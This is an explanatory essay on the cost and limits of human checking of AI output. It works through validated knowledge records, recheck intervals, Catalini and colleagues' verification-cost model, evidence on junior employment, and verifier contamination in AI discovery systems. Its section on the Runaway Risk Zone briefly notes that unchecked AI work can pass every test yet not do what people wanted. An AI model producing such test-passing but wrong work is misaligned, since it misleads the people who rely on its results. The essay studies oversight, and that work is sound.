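Suppose Alice needs 120 minutes to make and validate a record. A colleague would need 20 minutes to check the same claim without the record, but only 5 minutes to read it. Each use saves 15 minutes, so 8 uses make up for the time Alice spent.

Some colleagues will find that their case falls outside the record's scope, so they will have read it for nothing and still need a fresh check. In general, the number of uses a record needs is

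cost of the record ÷ [cost of a fresh check × (1 − share of uses outside the scope) − cost of reading]

If one use in five falls outside the scope, the break-even point is 120 ÷ (20 × 0.8 − 5) ≈ 10.9 uses, so the record saves time overall from the 11th use. With 99 users the company would save about 16 hours. But if 70% of uses fell outside the scope, breaking even would take 120 uses, and at 75% the record would never break even. For a record of (c), the advice to use a shared connection service, the share could easily come close to 75%, because so much of the advice depends on the team.

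The company also has to recover the cost of records that nobody reuses. If only one record in ten is reused, it must be used 110 times to recover the cost of all ten. Liu and colleagues ask researchers to develop ways to predict which knowledge is worth recording, and given these figures, the scheme seems to depend on such predictions.

So far the example assumes that everyone would otherwise do a fresh check, but often people would skip it. Suppose that a check would prevent $9 of damage on average, as it did for Alice's test system, and that an engineer's time costs $100 an hour. A fresh check costs $33, so it isn't worth doing. Reading the record costs $8.33, which is just worth it if the record is as reliable as a fresh check. Liu and colleagues describe this effect when they write that cheaper verification makes human validation viable. But each reader gains only 67 cents, so Alice's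 two hours would pay off only after 300 uses.

### Expiry and shared errors

Before it goes out of date, a record also has to be used enough times to justify making it. If the library gets a major new version every six months, a record that needs 11 uses must be used about twice a month.

Alice could extend its life by rechecking it. Frequent rechecks waste time, while rare ones leave people relying on a claim that may have become false. If a claim can become false at any time and nobody notices until the next recheck, it will have been false for half the interval on average. The cheapest interval is then roughly

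√[2 × cost of a recheck ÷ (uses per month × monthly chance of becoming false × loss per use)]

Alice should recheck every two months if a recheck costs $50, the record is used five times a month and has a 2.5% chance of becoming false each month, and each use of a false record loses $200. With twenty uses a month, she should recheck every month. For (a), the documented default, software could mark the record as expired whenever the team upgrades the library. An expiry rule for (c) is much harder to program, because (c) might go out of date when the only colleague who understands shared services leaves.

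Sharing also changes how errors spread. Suppose a claim is false and any checker has a 10% chance of missing the error. If a hundred engineers check it separately, about ten will accept it. If they all rely on one endorsement, there is a 10% chance that all hundred will accept it and a 90% chance that none will. The average is ten either way, but if accepting a false claim causes an outage, a hundred outages in one week can do far more damage than ten a week for ten weeks, because the same few people have to repair them. Separate checks also produce disagreement, and when ninety engineers reject a claim, the other ten will probably hear about it.

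Separate checks compare less well if the engineers share an outdated belief, because they will then all make the same mistake. A company that needs only one check can also make that check more thorough. If Alice's two-hour validation misses only 2% of false claims, the average number of people misled falls from ten to two. When somebody finds a mistake, a single correction reaches everyone.

But people who trust the record have little reason to look for mistakes. The company could also ask a random tenth of users to do a fresh check. If each of these checks finds 90% of errors, a false record would last about 11 uses on average. The extra work adds at most two minutes per use and raises the break-even point from 11 uses to at most 14.

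### Is human review a bottleneck?

An AI can draft records much faster than people can validate them, but Liu and colleagues argue that not everything needs the same scrutiny. They note that only 0.1% of Wikipedia articles have "Featured" status, which requires rigorous review, and that most rely on a looser consensus among editors. Similarly, experts could validate the high-stakes records while common patterns carry the label "unvalidated". A record could also start unvalidated and gain endorsements for particular uses over time.

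This makes the work manageable but doesn't remove the limit. Suppose the assistant drafts 1,000 records a month. Validating them all at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, the work of about twelve full-time engineers. Validating 5% would take 100 hours. If a better assistant drafted 10,000 records a month, the same 100 hours would cover only 0.5%, and everyone who used the rest would again have to check them themselves or use them unchecked. Wikipedia is also an easier case, because its rules require published sources that editors can check claims against.

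Experts can still use their time well. Alice could wait until three people have asked for a draft before she reviews it, unless an error would be very expensive. She would then waste little time on drafts that nobody needs, but the first three users would have to rely on an unreviewed draft.

### Who pays the validator?

Alice puts in most of the time a record takes but gets little of the benefit. If she uses it three times, she saves 33 minutes and is still 87 minutes worse off, while 99 colleagues save about 18 hours in total. Her name is also on the record, so people may blame her for a mistake in any project that uses it.

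Liu and colleagues urge organisations to reward validation as intellectual work, but don't say how. Paying for each validated record would encourage quick approvals. The study of misleading images found that paying for correct judgements worked better than paying for completed checks. A company could therefore plant known errors among the drafts and reward people who find them.

Catalini and colleagues describe another reason for Alice to hold back, which they call the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects an AI or records how she solved an unusual problem, she creates training data that helps automate her work. Experts as a group might be better off keeping this knowledge to themselves, but each gains from selling it before somebody else does. Alice may therefore be least willing to write down the judgements that would be most useful to others.

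Inside one company, a manager can count validation as part of Alice's job, but the problem is harder to solve between companies. Catalini and colleagues model companies whose checking helps everyone, for example by producing tools and precedents, while each company bears only part of the harm from its own unchecked AI work. A company adds checking effort until the next unit would cost more than the harm the company itself would avoid. Suppose each unit of effort is equally useful, but its cost rises in proportion to the effort already made. A company that bears 20% of the harm will then make only 20% of the effort that would be best for society. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would make the company bear more of the harm and so give it more reason to check.

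### A model of checking across the economy

This shortage of checking is one part of a larger theory, in which human checking sets the limit on what an economy gains from AI. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, the cost of verifying a task is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time until an answer is shown to be right or wrong, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. The delay adds to the cost of a check even if the expert spends only an hour on it, because she remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience reduces the cost, since an experienced expert can often foresee the outcome. But her wage may rise faster than her experience, and if doubling her experience triples her wage, a check costs 50% more.

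Having an AI do a task costs less as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. People hand over a task when the AI costs less than a human worker, and they can afford to verify it when checking costs less than they are willing to pay for safety. These two conditions divide all work into four zones. The table lists the zones, using the terms from Catalini and colleagues, with an invented number of tasks out of 100 for each.

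| | People can afford to check | People can't afford to check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper | Safe Industrial Zone: 40 | Runaway Risk Zone: 20 |
| Human work is cheaper | Human Artisan Zone: 10 | Pure Tacit Zone: 30 |

Alice's (a) and (b) belong in the Safe Industrial Zone. The advice in (c) probably belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone, because the assistant produces it for a few cents but its results take months to appear.

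Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply, minus the share that people can afford to check. In the table, this is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. But AI does 20 tasks that nobody can afford to check, so the gap understates the danger. They acknowledge this and point out that once AI can do every task more cheaply, the gap equals the share of tasks that AI does and nobody can afford to check, which would be 50% in this example.

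They expect companies to use AI in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway, because the savings are immediate and others bear part of the harm. Some of this work will pass every test and still fail to do what people wanted. If a company delegates 600 tasks a day, leaves a third unchecked, and 10% of the unchecked work fails this way, 20 bad results get through each day.

### The loss of junior work

The model also predicts that automation will make checking more expensive, because people learn to check work by first doing it. Junior programmers who fix small bugs eventually become the experts who can tell whether an AI's design is sound. In the simplest version of the model, experience changes each year by

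routine work + simulated practice − d × experience

where d is the share of experience that people lose each year. With one unit of routine work a year, no simulated practice and a d of 10%, experience settles at 10. If AI takes over 60% of the routine work, it eventually falls to 4, and at the same wage each check costs 2.5 times as much. The fall is slow. After ten years, experience would still be about 6.2, so companies could save on junior staff for a long time before they noticed a shortage of experts.

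Trainees could fill the gap by practicing on simulated cases, as pilots do. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to make such training much better, but they see a limit because they think an AI could do any task that people can simulate perfectly.

### What the model assumes

Several of these conclusions follow directly from assumptions. Catalini and colleagues assume that the amount of routine work people do doesn't increase as AI improves, and in their main illustration it shrinks steadily. They treat wages and safety budgets as given, although a shortage of experts would raise wages and attract more people to the profession. They also assume that AI becomes cheaper without limit while human checking depends on experience, so the gap widens. They estimate none of the quantities from data.

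The equation for experience also leaves out what people learn from checking. If juniors spent the 60% of their time that AI freed on reviewing its work, and learned half as much from reviewing as from doing the work, experience would settle at 7 instead of 4. Nobody knows whether half is realistic. Reviewers may learn a lot when they find errors but very little when they approve work they have hardly read.

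Direct evidence covers only the start of the predicted chain. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States, and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers stayed stable, and the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. The revised version (2026), with data to June 2026, found that young workers' employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of less-exposed workers of the same age. It also found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

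The 19% is a relative gap, so it doesn't mean 19% of these jobs disappeared. For example, if employment in the less-exposed occupations had grown by 10%, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 11%. Critics challenged the original finding as soon as it appeared, according to Fortune (2026).

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the effect in a government survey and didn't find it. Unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was no higher than usual for the season, and it did not rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one did not change the result. Wu also developed the model with two others, so she has tested a prediction close to her own.

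Both findings could be correct, since young people who can't get a job in programming may find one elsewhere. The payroll data are more relevant to the supply of checkers, because a graduate who becomes a teacher isn't learning to review software. But neither study measured what junior workers learn, or whether companies with fewer of them later become worse at checking. Catalini and colleagues cite research on robotic surgery, in which trainee surgeons had less chance to operate and had to learn essential skills unofficially. This suggests that automation can disrupt training, but that some people still manage to learn.

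### How much cheaper could AI make checking?

In the model, AI can reduce the cost of checking by shortening the feedback delay or by helping experts check more per hour. The saving depends on how much of the check is judgement. Suppose a 20-minute check of (b) takes 15 minutes of finding settings and redoing sums, and 5 minutes of judgement. An AI that did the first part instantly and reliably would make the check four times as fast. If the proportions were reversed for (c), the same AI would make that check only a third faster.

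The gain is largest where people can confirm an answer without understanding how the AI found it. Catalini and colleagues call this "easy verification" and cite mathematical proofs as an example. The fastest checker took less than four minutes to check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so human reading speed did not limit the check.

Software that people use in the real world is harder to check. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) describes two gaps that automatic checks leave open. Written requirements may not capture what people want, and the model of the world used in testing may differ from the real one. Developers can sometimes close both gaps for a particular claim, but not in general, because the world keeps changing. The paper therefore recommends checking automatically during development and regularly revising the requirements based on people's judgement and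 experience with the running software. For example, an AI could test Alice's shared service against a thousand simulated failures, but her team might discover only after a real failure that nobody had written down who should answer the phone.

An AI checker may also share the errors of the AI it checks. Catalini and colleagues represent this with a penalty, which they assume is much larger than 1 but do not measure. In the earlier example, two checkers each missed 20% of errors. If their misses overlapped completely, together they missed five times as many errors as they would have if their misses were independent. The actual penalty will vary between tasks.

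Making each check easier doesn't necessarily reduce the total work of checking. Ma points out that a scientific community can filter its literature only while the work per check, multiplied by the number of papers, stays within its capacity. If AI halves the work per check but triples the number of papers, the total work rises by 50%. Ma expects verification to fall behind because one improved generator can produce many more papers, while a checker has to examine each one. But people can also run many copies of an AI checker, so Ma's argument depends on AI checkers remaining weak. Ma cites tests in which they missed most of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts or had similar trouble judging whether results could be reproduced.

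Alice can learn as much about the assistant's error rate from a random sample of 300 answers as she can about a program's from 300 random tests, whether the assistant gave 10,000 answers that month or 10 million. Monitoring an average therefore needn't require more checking as AI output grows. But the sample wouldn't show which of the other answers were wrong, and it works only if somebody can recognise an error, which is the difficulty with (c).

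### When checking limits discovery

The same limits apply to AI systems that search for new knowledge. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidates, such as proofs or molecules, and passes them to a verifier. It keeps those the verifier accepts and learns from them before generating more. When repeated discoveries within a round are rare, the expected number of new discoveries per round is about

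[budget ÷ (cost of generating + cost of checking)] × v × r

where the two costs are per candidate, v is the share of candidates that are both valid and new, and r is the share of these that the verifier accepts.

Suppose the budget is $1,000, a candidate costs 10 cents to generate and $9.90 to check, v is 5% and r is 90%. The budget covers 100 candidates, which yield 4.5 discoveries. If generation were free, the budget would cover only one more candidate, and the yield would still be about 4.5. If the cost of checking halved, the yield would be about 8.9. Expensive checking therefore limits the rate of discovery, however cheap generation becomes.

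The cap assumes that the system runs the full check on every candidate. Using a quick filter first to discard most of the bad candidates could raise the cap considerably, but Avestimehr and colleagues note that the gain depends on how well the filter ranks candidates. They derived these results mathematically and did not test them on a working system.

The verifier's accuracy matters more as the search goes on. Suppose that half of all candidates are invalid and the verifier wrongly accepts 1% of those. With the numbers above, about 10% of the newly accepted results are false. Once the system has found most of the easy results, v might fall to 0.5%, with repeats making up the difference. The same verifier would then accept slightly more false results than new true ones. To bring the false share back to about 10%, it could wrongly accept only 0.1% of invalid candidates. Avestimehr and colleagues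 call this the contamination trap. Lean largely avoids it because it almost never accepts an invalid proof, but a person reviewing design advice has no such protection.

Alice's company could have the same problem with its Knowledge Objects. In the first few months, many of the assistant's drafts would contain something useful that nobody had recorded. Later, most would repeat existing records or be wrong, and a growing share of the new records that reviewers approved would be false, even if they were just as careful. Liu and colleagues eventually want developers to train models with Knowledge Objects in mind. If the company trained its assistant on the approved records, the assistant could learn the false ones and repeat them in its next drafts.
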